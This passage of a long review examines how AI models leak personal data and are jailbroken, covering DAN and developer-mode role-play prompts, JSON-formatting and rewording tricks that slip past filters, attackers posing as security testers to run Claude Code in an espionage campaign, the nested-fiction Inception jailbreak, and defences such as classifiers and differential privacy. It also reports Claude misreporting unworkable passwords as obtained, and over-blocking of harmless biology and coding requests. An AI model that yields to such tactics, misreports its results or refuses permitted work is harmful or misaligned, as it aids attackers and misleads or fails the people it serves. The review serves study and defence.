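|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 37.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus | 45.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 92.5% | 99.5% |

The average leak rate rose from 52.3% with plain requests to 86.3% with the step-by-step request. With the step-by-step request, the models leaked the most sensitive data, such as card and social security numbers, 55% of the time, compared with 98% for names, job titles and similar details. Llama revealed social security numbers in response to 4% of plain requests and all step-by-step requests.

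The reasoning itself may not have caused the increase. In the step-by-step request, the researchers also told the model to put its steps and final answer into a JSON structure, and players in HackerOne's contest had found that asking for JSON could get secrets past simple filters. A third version, with the JSON structure but no reasoning, would have separated the two effects. Because the researchers asked each model directly for the data, the rates don't measure how often a model would repeat it while working on something else.

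The harm this does depends on who can read the reasoning. Someone who sees their own phone number repeated has lost nothing. The danger is greater if the operator's staff can read the logs, or if the number belongs to another customer whose record the system retrieved. Closed models may hide their reasoning, and in 35% of cases o3 returned a message saying it could not share its reasoning.

### Facts inferred from writing

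A model can also reveal personal facts that nobody wrote down. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked for facts such as where the writer lived, their age and their occupation. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and it needed a small fraction of the time and money that people did. Staab and colleagues have also studied chatbots that steer a friendly conversation so that users give away more clues.

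There is a small chance that a model tested on Reddit comments has seen the same user mention a home town elsewhere in its training text. Makhlouf and colleagues avoided this problem by testing ten open models from several families on 525 invented conversations. In their example, a post complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, mentions paying 28 for tea and snacks, and recalls watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. A model could infer from these details that the writer probably lives in Qatar and is about 30, without having memorised anything about this person.

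The same example shows how inference can go wrong. The researchers also conclude that the writer is probably a man, because buying tea at the roadside is more common among men there. This stereotype will be false for many writers. A false guess can still do harm if an employer or insurer acts on it, so testers who count only correct guesses will miss this harm.

Larger models were generally better at this within the same family, but not across families. Llama 2 13B did worse than several smaller models, and Gemma 4 12B did better than the larger Qwen3 14B. The last comparison is less convincing because Gemma 4 12B also judged whether free-text answers were correct.

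Refusals are hard to apply when a user asks a model to infer personal details from a text. A request for a stranger's phone number is easy to recognise, but a stalker, a novelist or a teacher setting an exercise might each ask the model to guess where a writer comes from. Checking the training data doesn't help either, because the clues are in the text the user supplies.

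## Failures observed in deployed assistants

Outside the laboratory, nobody controls the prompts or scores every reply, but there is better evidence of what people really try. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, all shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They relied mostly on users' own tags to identify jailbreaks, and counted 1,405 (9.3%). As a check, three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.925).

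Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

When Shen and colleagues mapped prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks fell close to ordinary requests for games and stories, many of which ask ChatGPT to play a character. A filter that blocks prompts for resembling known jailbreaks could therefore also block many harmless games. The researchers don't give the share of jailbreaks that used role-play, and any single figure would depend heavily on the definition, because many of the prompts combine several tactics.

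*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) sorted 78 prompts from one website into three types. The most common was pretending, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023). This type includes playing a character and presenting a request as a scientific experiment. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) still listed role-play among the most used approaches.

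### The rise and decline of DAN

In the best-known jailbreak, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), users told ChatGPT to become a character of that name and repeatedly said the character was free of OpenAI's rules. Shen and colleagues' collection of prompts begins in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's launch. The earliest prompt they found from the original DAN family appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear on other forums and on Discord about a month later.

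In one of the more elaborate families that followed, users told ChatGPT that it was in a special developer mode and added several other tactics. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the original family. The last prompt from the original family dates from 11 October 2023, and Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fixes had made that family ineffective.

To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, the researchers took five from each of the 11 largest families, combined each one with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy banned, and asked every question five times. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-3.5 answered.

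| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The rate for plain questions is high because the list included questions about political campaigning and legal and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 usually answered without any jailbreak. Questions about illegal activity show the effect of jailbreaks more clearly. The March version answered 5.3% of those when asked plainly and an average of 51.7% with a jailbreak.

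Five of the jailbreaks still succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Most of the jailbreaks then failed on the November version, which was much less likely to answer a request with a jailbreak added than one asked plainly.

OpenAI seems to have made the system recognise the jailbreaks themselves, whatever question came with them. The November version refused even harmless questions, such as what one plus one is, when Shen and colleagues attached the old jailbreaks to them. Altering about 5% of the words in the jailbreaks partly undid this fix, raising the best one's success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%.

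The fix therefore worked much better against particular prompts than against the tactic they used. This fits the later experiments, in which the DAN prompt made commercial models less likely to write malicious code, while prompts using newly invented villains still worked.

### Attackers who posed as security testers

In a spying operation that came to light in late 2025, the attackers played a character themselves, unlike DAN users, who ask the assistant to play one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

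Companies often pay security firms to try to break into their systems, a service called penetration testing. The attackers claimed to work for such firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part.

The false role may have mattered less than that suggests, because the attackers' software also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. A request to check whether a password works, for example, reveals little about who stole it. Anthropic did not test the two tactics separately, so the false role might have achieved much less alone.

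Once Claude had accepted the work, it looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote programs to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Outside security specialists were sceptical of that estimate, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

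Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Jailbroken answers can be unhelpful in other settings too, but these attackers could test most answers immediately and discard the bad ones.

The false role helped the attackers get started, but their sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the operation in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It later improved the classifiers it uses to detect cyberattacks.

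A single request from someone posing as a tester can look exactly like one from a real tester. A long series of break-in attempts against unrelated organisations is easier to recognise, but only to someone who can see all of it. A more patient group that spread its attempts across many accounts, or across several companies' models, would have been harder to catch.

*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial penetration-testing tool on jailbroken Claude models. Anyone who buys such a tool benefits from the jailbreak without having to find one. Although the tool is labelled "penetration testing", it is useful to thieves as well as hired testers.

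Refusing requests about security flaws can hinder people who are trying to fix them. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models over concerns that people could coax them into revealing security flaws in software, according to Penn Today. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes an argument that the prompts at issue were ordinary defensive requests, and that a model that can't answer them will be worse at fixing bugs. It also quotes Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, who described the behavior to The Atlantic as "the model working as intended".

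The defenders' argument is strong because people have to find a flaw before they can repair it. The risk remains, though, because an attacker can send the same request and get the same answer. Claiming a false role works well because so many people who make these requests are telling the truth about who they are.

### Real phone numbers in ordinary answers

Some failures occur without role-play or any other trick. In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out real people's phone numbers. One of those people, a software developer in Israel, started to receive customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number, according to *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026). Guo also covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. The University of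 Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) described that research as ongoing.

Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, then asked five assistants for his own phone number.

| Assistant | His phone number | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Gave a number he had used for many years | Gave an old home address and a namesake's number |
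| Claude | Refused | Still refused when told that Novak had shared the number before |
| Gemini | Refused | Offered his public email addresses, and named him when given a number he shares freely |
| Grok | Refused | Noticed that he was asking about himself |
| Perplexity | Refused | Gave his username on Signal, a messaging app |

ChatGPT probably looked up its first answer on the web. The old number and address were both in a PDF of a government records request Novak had made in 2016, and he concluded that ChatGPT had taken them from there. It could in principle have memorised the document instead.

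When Novak asked for another number for himself in California, ChatGPT's second answer was the real number of a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area. A tester would misclassify this answer as a successful disclosure if they checked only whether the number existed, or as harmless if they checked only whether it was the journalist's.

The Israeli developer's case also looks like a wrong association, since the callers apparently wanted a company. It is unclear where Gemini got his number. It could have memorised the number, found it on a web page or invented one that happened to be his. He received repeated calls, so it is less likely that Gemini invented a new number each time, although a model can also repeat the same invented answer.

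None of the cases above confirms that a chatbot recalled a number from its training data, though Novak writes that people assume the numbers come from there. The 2023 extraction of ChatGPT's training data shows that such recall is possible, but the Enron experiments suggest that it is rare for details that appear only a few times. For a private person whose number is on one or two obscure pages, a search tool seems the more likely source.

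How a person can stop the calls depends on whether the model looked up their number or had learned it. Novak could ask the website's owner to remove the PDF, which might stop the lookup but would not change what a model had already learned. The Israeli developer had a harder problem, because the people who reached him had probably never asked for him. If they had asked for a company's customer service line, a rule against giving out a named person's private number would not have helped.

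In Novak's test, the choice of assistant mattered more than the wording of the request. ChatGPT gave him the number when he asked an ordinary question. More forceful requests did not work on the assistants that refused. Grok, for example, still withheld the number after he said it was a matter of life and death.

The test covers only one man with an unusually public job, so it can't show which assistant is safest in general. It does show that some of the protections are narrow. Perplexity withheld a phone number but not a Signal username, which can also let strangers contact someone. Gemini wouldn't provide Novak's number when given his name, but it would identify him from a number. A tester who tries only one kind of contact detail, or only looks up numbers from names, would miss these differences.

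### Questions that could help a stalker

In October 2026, Mehrotra's article *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* warned that such prompts could help stalkers spy on their victims. The article appears to draw on *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same four chatbots. That study mainly examined the advice that victims receive, and the university announced it under the headline *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*.

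Prakash and colleagues gathered 1,183 questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora about partners who use technology to spy on, harass or control someone. They removed those that didn't fit and chose 193 that covered many kinds of abuse. Of these, 54 seemed like they might come from an abuser. One person, for example, asked whether any spyware worked properly on a particular iPhone.

The researchers put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots designed for victims of partner abuse, Ruth (built on Claude) and Aimee (built on GPT). All four gave some answers that could help an abuser, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the suspicious questions.

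That two-thirds rate is very uncertain. Experts checked all 193 of GPT-4o's answers by hand but only 49 from each of the other chatbots, including six answers to suspicious questions. If the rate comes from those six, it means four answers out of six, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 22% to 96%, even if the six questions were a random sample.

The setup also makes the result harder to interpret. Every question to GPT-4o and Claude came with a statement that the user was a victim of partner abuse who wanted help to stay safe, and an instruction telling the model that it was an advocate for victims. This was sensible for testing advice to victims, but it gave the suspicious questions something like a false role. The experiment can't show how often the models would have helped without this context.

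"Manipulative prompts" is a slightly misleading description, because people had already asked most of the questions online and the researchers were not trying to trick the models. An abuser could still learn from the setup that claiming to be the victim might help, but the study did not measure how much this helps.

The models also did badly on questions from apparent victims of abuse. Experts judged 86% of 268 answers to be inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. Many lacked a warning that an abuser who loses access to a device may become more dangerous. The models also recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, in 21 cases where it would not help, such as against spyware already on a phone.

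Training the models to refuse more often could make this worse. A victim who suspects that a partner has installed spyware needs to know what spyware can do, and the partner might ask for the same information. Prakash and colleagues note that spyware and parental control apps often have similar features and differ mainly in whether the person being watched has agreed. As with penetration testing, the right response depends on facts about people that the model cannot check.

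The rates are also out of date. The tested versions of GPT-4o and Claude were from August 2024 and February 2025, and the tests did not include models that reason at length before answering. Newer assistants may recognise suspicious questions more often, although a user who plausibly claims to be the victim could still mislead them.

### Reporting a jailbreak and checking the repair

Some people who find a failure in a deployed assistant announce it publicly, as Piantadosi did with a biased function ChatGPT wrote. Others tell the company first, as the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data did. Public posts put more pressure on the company but also let attackers exploit the failure before it can release a fix.

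Shen and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI and four other organisations. When they submitted their paper, only the group behind the Vicuna model had acknowledged the report. OpenAI's November 2023 model nevertheless blocked most of the jailbreaks. The researchers inferred the fix from the model's behaviour and couldn't tell whether their report had contributed to it.

A jailbreak can also affect many companies at once. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, published a note about two jailbreaks that worked with the same wording on several companies' products. One of them, called Inception, places one fictional scenario inside another. The note lists eight affected products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each company had to make its own repair, since no single patch could fix them all. The shared weakness probably lies in how the companies train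 their models to follow instructions.

In December 2026 a researcher complained that Anthropic had failed to fix the Inception jailbreak. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, summarises the complaint and links to IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. In July the researcher had described seven jailbreaks, found with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, that got models to give dangerous information, such as instructions for making drugs. Two worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

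Shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch, the researcher tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. According to iGuRu.gr, the researcher also says that Anthropic did not answer further reports. This is only the researcher's account, and it lacks a few details that would make it much easier to judge.

The researcher would need to report how often the jailbreak worked before and after the repair. A repair that cut its success rate from 60% to 2% would be a big improvement, but someone who kept trying would probably still succeed eventually, so "resolved" and "still works" could both be defensible descriptions. The researcher would also need to name the model and the product, since Anthropic offers several models and a repair to one might not reach the others.

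The complaint is still more serious than a report that a reworded prompt had worked. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that blocking known wording is one of the easier repairs, though also easy to get around. If exactly the same prompts still worked reliably on the same product, it is hard to see what Anthropic had resolved.

Companies could prevent many of these disputes by saying what they tested. A useful reply to a reporter would say which versions the fix covers, how often the prompt worked before and after the fix, over a stated number of tries, and whether reworded prompts also failed. The reporter could then repeat the test.

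### Why the cases can't give a failure rate

Cases like these are better evidence than laboratory tests that a failure happens in real use, because they record what attackers have actually tried, such as posing as a security tester. But a case doesn't show how many similar conversations ended in a refusal. In October 2026, for instance, *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described how journalists at Transformer got Claude Opus 4.6 to write an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. It took a long conversation, and the result is little evidence of how Anthropic's newer models behave.

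People also notice some failures much more easily than others. If $N$ is the number of conversations of some kind, $p$ the share that fail and $d$ the share of failures that someone notices and reports, then the expected number of known cases is

$$K = N\,p\,d.$$

Suppose that there are 1,000 successful uses of an assistant in noisy cyberattacks and that investigators discover half of them. That produces 500 known cases. Suppose there are also 100,000 answers that quietly help someone find an address, and that only one in 1,000 ever comes to light. That produces 100 known cases. The cyberattacks would look five times as common as the disclosures, even though the disclosures were 100 times as common. (These numbers are invented, but the difference in $d$ is plausible, since someone whose address a chatbot gives out usually has no way of knowing.)

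Collections of jailbreaks have similar gaps. Shen and colleagues found people on Discord who asked others not to share their prompts on public platforms, so that companies would not notice them. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. A collection of public prompts therefore tends to miss the newest and most carefully guarded ones, and it can't show how often people use the prompts it contains.

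Even a very low failure rate can affect many people. Prakash and colleagues cite a figure of about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. If one user in a million received a stranger's private number each week, that would be about 700 disclosures a week. A red team that sent 10,000 ordinary requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, would have about a 1% chance of seeing any failures.

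Only the companies that run the assistants have the records needed to estimate how often an assistant gives out private information or helps with a crime. They could draw a random sample of conversations, remove identifying details and have people check for these failures. Each company's estimate would still cover only its own models. Anthropic, for example, could count the requests that the 2025 spies sent to Claude, but not any they sent to another company's model.

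## Tests of defences

A good test of a defence uses prompts that the developer didn't train on, because small changes in wording can partly get around a fix, as they did with OpenAI's fix for the DAN prompts. It also counts the harmless requests that the defence blocks, since a model that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak.

Two narrow defences have already had some success: limiting a model's movement along the Assistant Axis, and training it on varied harmless programs for cases where it can write only code. Other defences are broader.

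### Training a model to ignore the character

*Disentangling Intent from Role* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a model's decision to refuse a harmful request should not depend on the character it is playing. The model can word its refusal differently as a pirate than as a librarian, but it should refuse in both roles. The researchers train for this with self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve against each other over several rounds.

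The attacker is a program that evolves descriptions of characters, much like the 2025 search that nearly eliminated GPT-4o's refusals, and it starts from the same 35 descriptions. Unlike the earlier program, it also counts the success of a description's descendants toward its score, so it doesn't discard promising descriptions too early.

The defender is the chat model, which trains on the characters that beat it. Its loss has three parts:

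$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIC}}$$

The first is the usual preference loss, applied to pairs of safe and harmful answers. The second trains the model to reproduce good answers to harmless requests, so that it doesn't learn to refuse too much. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set how much the second and third parts count. The third part is new:

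$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIC}} = \mathbb{E}_{p,q}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid p, q)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a harmful request, $p$ is a character, and the divergence measures how far the model's reply in character differs from its reply to the plain request. Suppose a model refuses a plain request 99% of the time but refuses 20% when playing a smuggler. If refusing and complying are the only options, the divergence is about 1.54. If training raises the smuggler's refusals to 95%, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

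The researchers hold the plain reply fixed during each step. Otherwise the two replies could also come to agree because the model became as compliant without the character as with it. But the model then copies its plain behaviour, including any answers it already gives to harmful requests.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them with characters that another search had evolved against a different model. The table gives average rates over seven sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones.

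| Training added | Qwen, harmful replies | Qwen, harmless requests refused | Llama, harmful replies | Llama, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| Preference pairs only | 44.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Sample answers only | 12.2% | 19.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

The new part of the loss accounts for less of the improvement than it appears to in the table. When the researchers trained with only the other two parts, harmful replies already fell to 9.9% for Qwen and 7.2% for Llama. Some of the remaining failures may not be due to role-play. The worst results, 17.6% and 13.3%, came from the questions that Shen and colleagues wrote to test DAN. The original models had given harmful replies to 32.9% and 13.3% of those questions without being asked to play a character.

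However, each model also refused about four or five more harmless requests in every hundred. Several of these test sets consist of requests that look dangerous, so ordinary users would probably see a smaller increase.

Harmless role-play got only slightly worse. On CharacterEval, a test of how well models play characters, average scores for consistency, conversation and appeal fell by at most 0.06 points, from starting values of about 2.7 to 3.6. But these averages could hide a drop for villains, which models already play badly. The 2025 test that scored models separately on heroes and villains would be a better check.

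The method is better suited to villain role-play than to prompts in which the user claims a profession. A villain role gives the model no reason to help with a crime, but a model that learned to ignore every claim about the user would be less useful to real nurses.

### Ranking the operator's instructions above the user's

A model can resist DAN prompts if it has learned whose instructions take priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes training models to rank the operator's system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above text from web pages and other tool outputs.

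The training examples cover two situations. If a lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher-ranked one, the model should follow it. For example, a bookshop's assistant can answer in Spanish when a customer asks it to. If the two conflict, as when a customer tells the assistant to forget the shop and print its hidden instructions, the model should answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

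Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although they had left jailbreaks out of the training data. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

Ranking instructions helps only when a higher-ranked instruction covers the request. If the operator has written nothing about villains, a user's request for one doesn't conflict with the operator's instructions. The operator may also assign the character, as the researchers did through the system prompt in the 2023 toxicity experiment. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o-mini was its first model trained to rank instructions, but Collu and colleagues used invented villains to get it to answer 39 of 40 forbidden questions.

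Models don't always follow the operator's instructions when a user's messages directly conflict with them. In the 2026 personality experiment, the operator's instructions gave GPT-4o a stable character, but the user's messages pushed it most of the way to the opposite one. Ranking the operator's instructions above the user's is therefore a reasonable defence against blunt attempts to cancel the rules, but a weak one against gradual persuasion.

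### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A separate classifier can block harmful text even if the model has already agreed to write it. Anthropic tested this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mainly about chemical and other weapons. They used a language model to generate training examples from it in many styles and languages. With these examples, they trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the reply as the model writes it and stop it partway through if necessary.

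Checking the output helps even when the model has already begun a harmful answer or can reply only in code, because a separate system can still block the text. But the constitution has to cover the subject, so a classifier for weapons won't flag code that makes sexist hiring decisions or an answer that contains a stranger's phone number.

The researchers first offered a prototype to outside red-teamers, with rewards of up to $15,000. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical.

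A later version of the classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic much less, by 0.38 percentage points. On 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. A judge model compared each answer with a list of topics that a good answer should cover, so a jailbreak didn't count as successful just because the model hadn't refused.

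Anthropic then ran a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic listed role-play scenarios among the successful strategies, along with ciphers and harmless-sounding substitutes for dangerous words. Role-play could therefore still help against a system with separate classifiers, though the published account doesn't show whether it would have worked alone.

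The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses classifiers that read the question and the reply together, because a reply can look harmless by itself, for instance if "water" stands for a poison that the user named earlier. To save money, a first stage checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive second stage. The first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a score from the model's own activations.

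| Measure | 2025 system | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team hours | over 3,000 (prototype), about 3,700 (public demonstration) | over 1,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | none (prototype), one (public demonstration) | none |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 points added | 0.05% in total |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |

The main measure in the 2026 work is the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand red-team queries. The researchers count only participants whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, because others may have joined for the free access, and including them would have made the system look safer. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. With only one discovery, the true rate could easily be five times higher, so this figure is too uncertain for a precise comparison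 with any other system that did well.

Even if a classifier wrongly blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 95% of those. In a million requests, it would block 95 dangerous ones and about 500 harmless ones. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic now does in some products, reduces the harm from these mistakes.

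### Removing personal data and hiding it

Classifiers and refusals leave memorised data in the model. Other defences try to keep it out or take it out again, with mixed success.

| Defence | Effect on the information |
|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Keeps one copy, which the model is much less likely to memorise |
| Filtering training text | Removes whatever the filter recognises |
| Differential privacy | Limits what the model can learn from any one record |
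| Unlearning | Aims to remove it, but often only hides it |
| Output filter | Hides it |

Removing duplicates from training data takes little compute and makes models much less likely to reproduce text that appears many times. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models produce a passage that occurs ten times in the training text about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often as models trained on the original text. But an address in a thousand different emails can remain in the training data, because none of the emails is a copy of another.

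Filtering removes personal data before the model can learn it, so it is the only defence here that can rule out a leak of a particular phone number, apart from lucky guesses. Filtering software can find most email addresses by their format, but it is much worse at finding a sentence that identifies a patient by her job and village. Filtering must come before training, because redacting the Enron emails afterwards did not stop LLaDA from restoring many of the hidden addresses.

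Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much one record can change the result, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the record makes essentially no difference. At $\varepsilon = 2$, it can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, and at $\varepsilon = 8$, about 3,000 times. Developers enforce this limit by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

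The strength of the privacy guarantee depends heavily on what counts as a record. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained from the start with $\varepsilon \le 2$, counting each stretch of 1,024 tokens as a record. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with the beginnings of training passages. But the guarantee weakens quickly for repeated details, because the limit for $k$ records together is $k\varepsilon$. For a phone number that appears in ten different stretches, the factor becomes $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice.

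The noise added by differential privacy also makes models worse. Google described VaultGemma as about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier, which few companies would accept in a general assistant. Differential privacy is more practical for fine-tuning on private records. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas and colleagues, 2023) tested it on fine-tuned GPT-2 models with $\varepsilon = 8$ and found that it greatly reduced leakage, though about 3% of the personal data still leaked.

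Unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model forget chosen text without retraining it from scratch. It would help people who ask a company to delete their data, but it is hard to verify. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examined models that retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten. Storing the parameters with less precision, which people often do to save memory, raised that share to 83%. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding them mostly undid the change. Some newer methods may do better, but a tester can't conclude that knowledge has been removed just because the model fails to answer.

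Output filters block data without removing it from the model. Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that a filter that compares replies with the training text can block every exact copy and still miss copies with small changes, a result they called "a false sense of privacy". Filters are still useful for data with a fixed format, such as card numbers, and for secrets in the current context that no change to training could protect.

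None of the changes to training helps when an assistant looks a number up on the web, as ChatGPT probably did with Matt Novak's.

### Released models in late 2026

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference. Verification addresses a failure that better refusals can't fix, because it lets a real security firm prove its identity and makes it harder for someone else to pose as one.

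Fable's first months show how hard it is to set such safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions overall, including some harmless ones. That is far above the 0.05% for the 2026 classifiers, but a session contains many requests, and Fable's safeguards were much broader. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as apparently "quite sensitive" and frustrating for users.

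Three days after Fable's launch, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model, though the order formally covered only foreign nationals. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic attributed the order to a reported jailbreak, which it said had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic also reported that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It still suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks isn't currently possible.

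Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The classifier also wrongly flagged more requests during routine coding and debugging. The blocking rate is better evidence that this one technique was fixed than that the model resists attacks in general.

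*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic later cut biology blocks by about 85%, with virology and toxicology still off limits. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, but still reported fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Without attack success rates from before and after each change, outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up to reduce blocks.

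OpenAI gives a clearer comparison for GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and later detection add protection beyond the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses more context from a user's other conversations, which should help against attackers who split a task into innocent-looking pieces.

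OpenAI reports that Astra handled difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming more safely than its predecessor, and needlessly refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and this applies equally well to jailbreaks.

Google's figures are harder to use because the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for a model older than Gemini 4, gives automated safety scores only as changes from the previous model, such as 0.10 percentage points on text. Without the previous model's scores, a reader can't tell whether the model fails on one harmful request in ten or one in a thousand. The companies' tests also differ too much in prompts and scoring to support a ranking.

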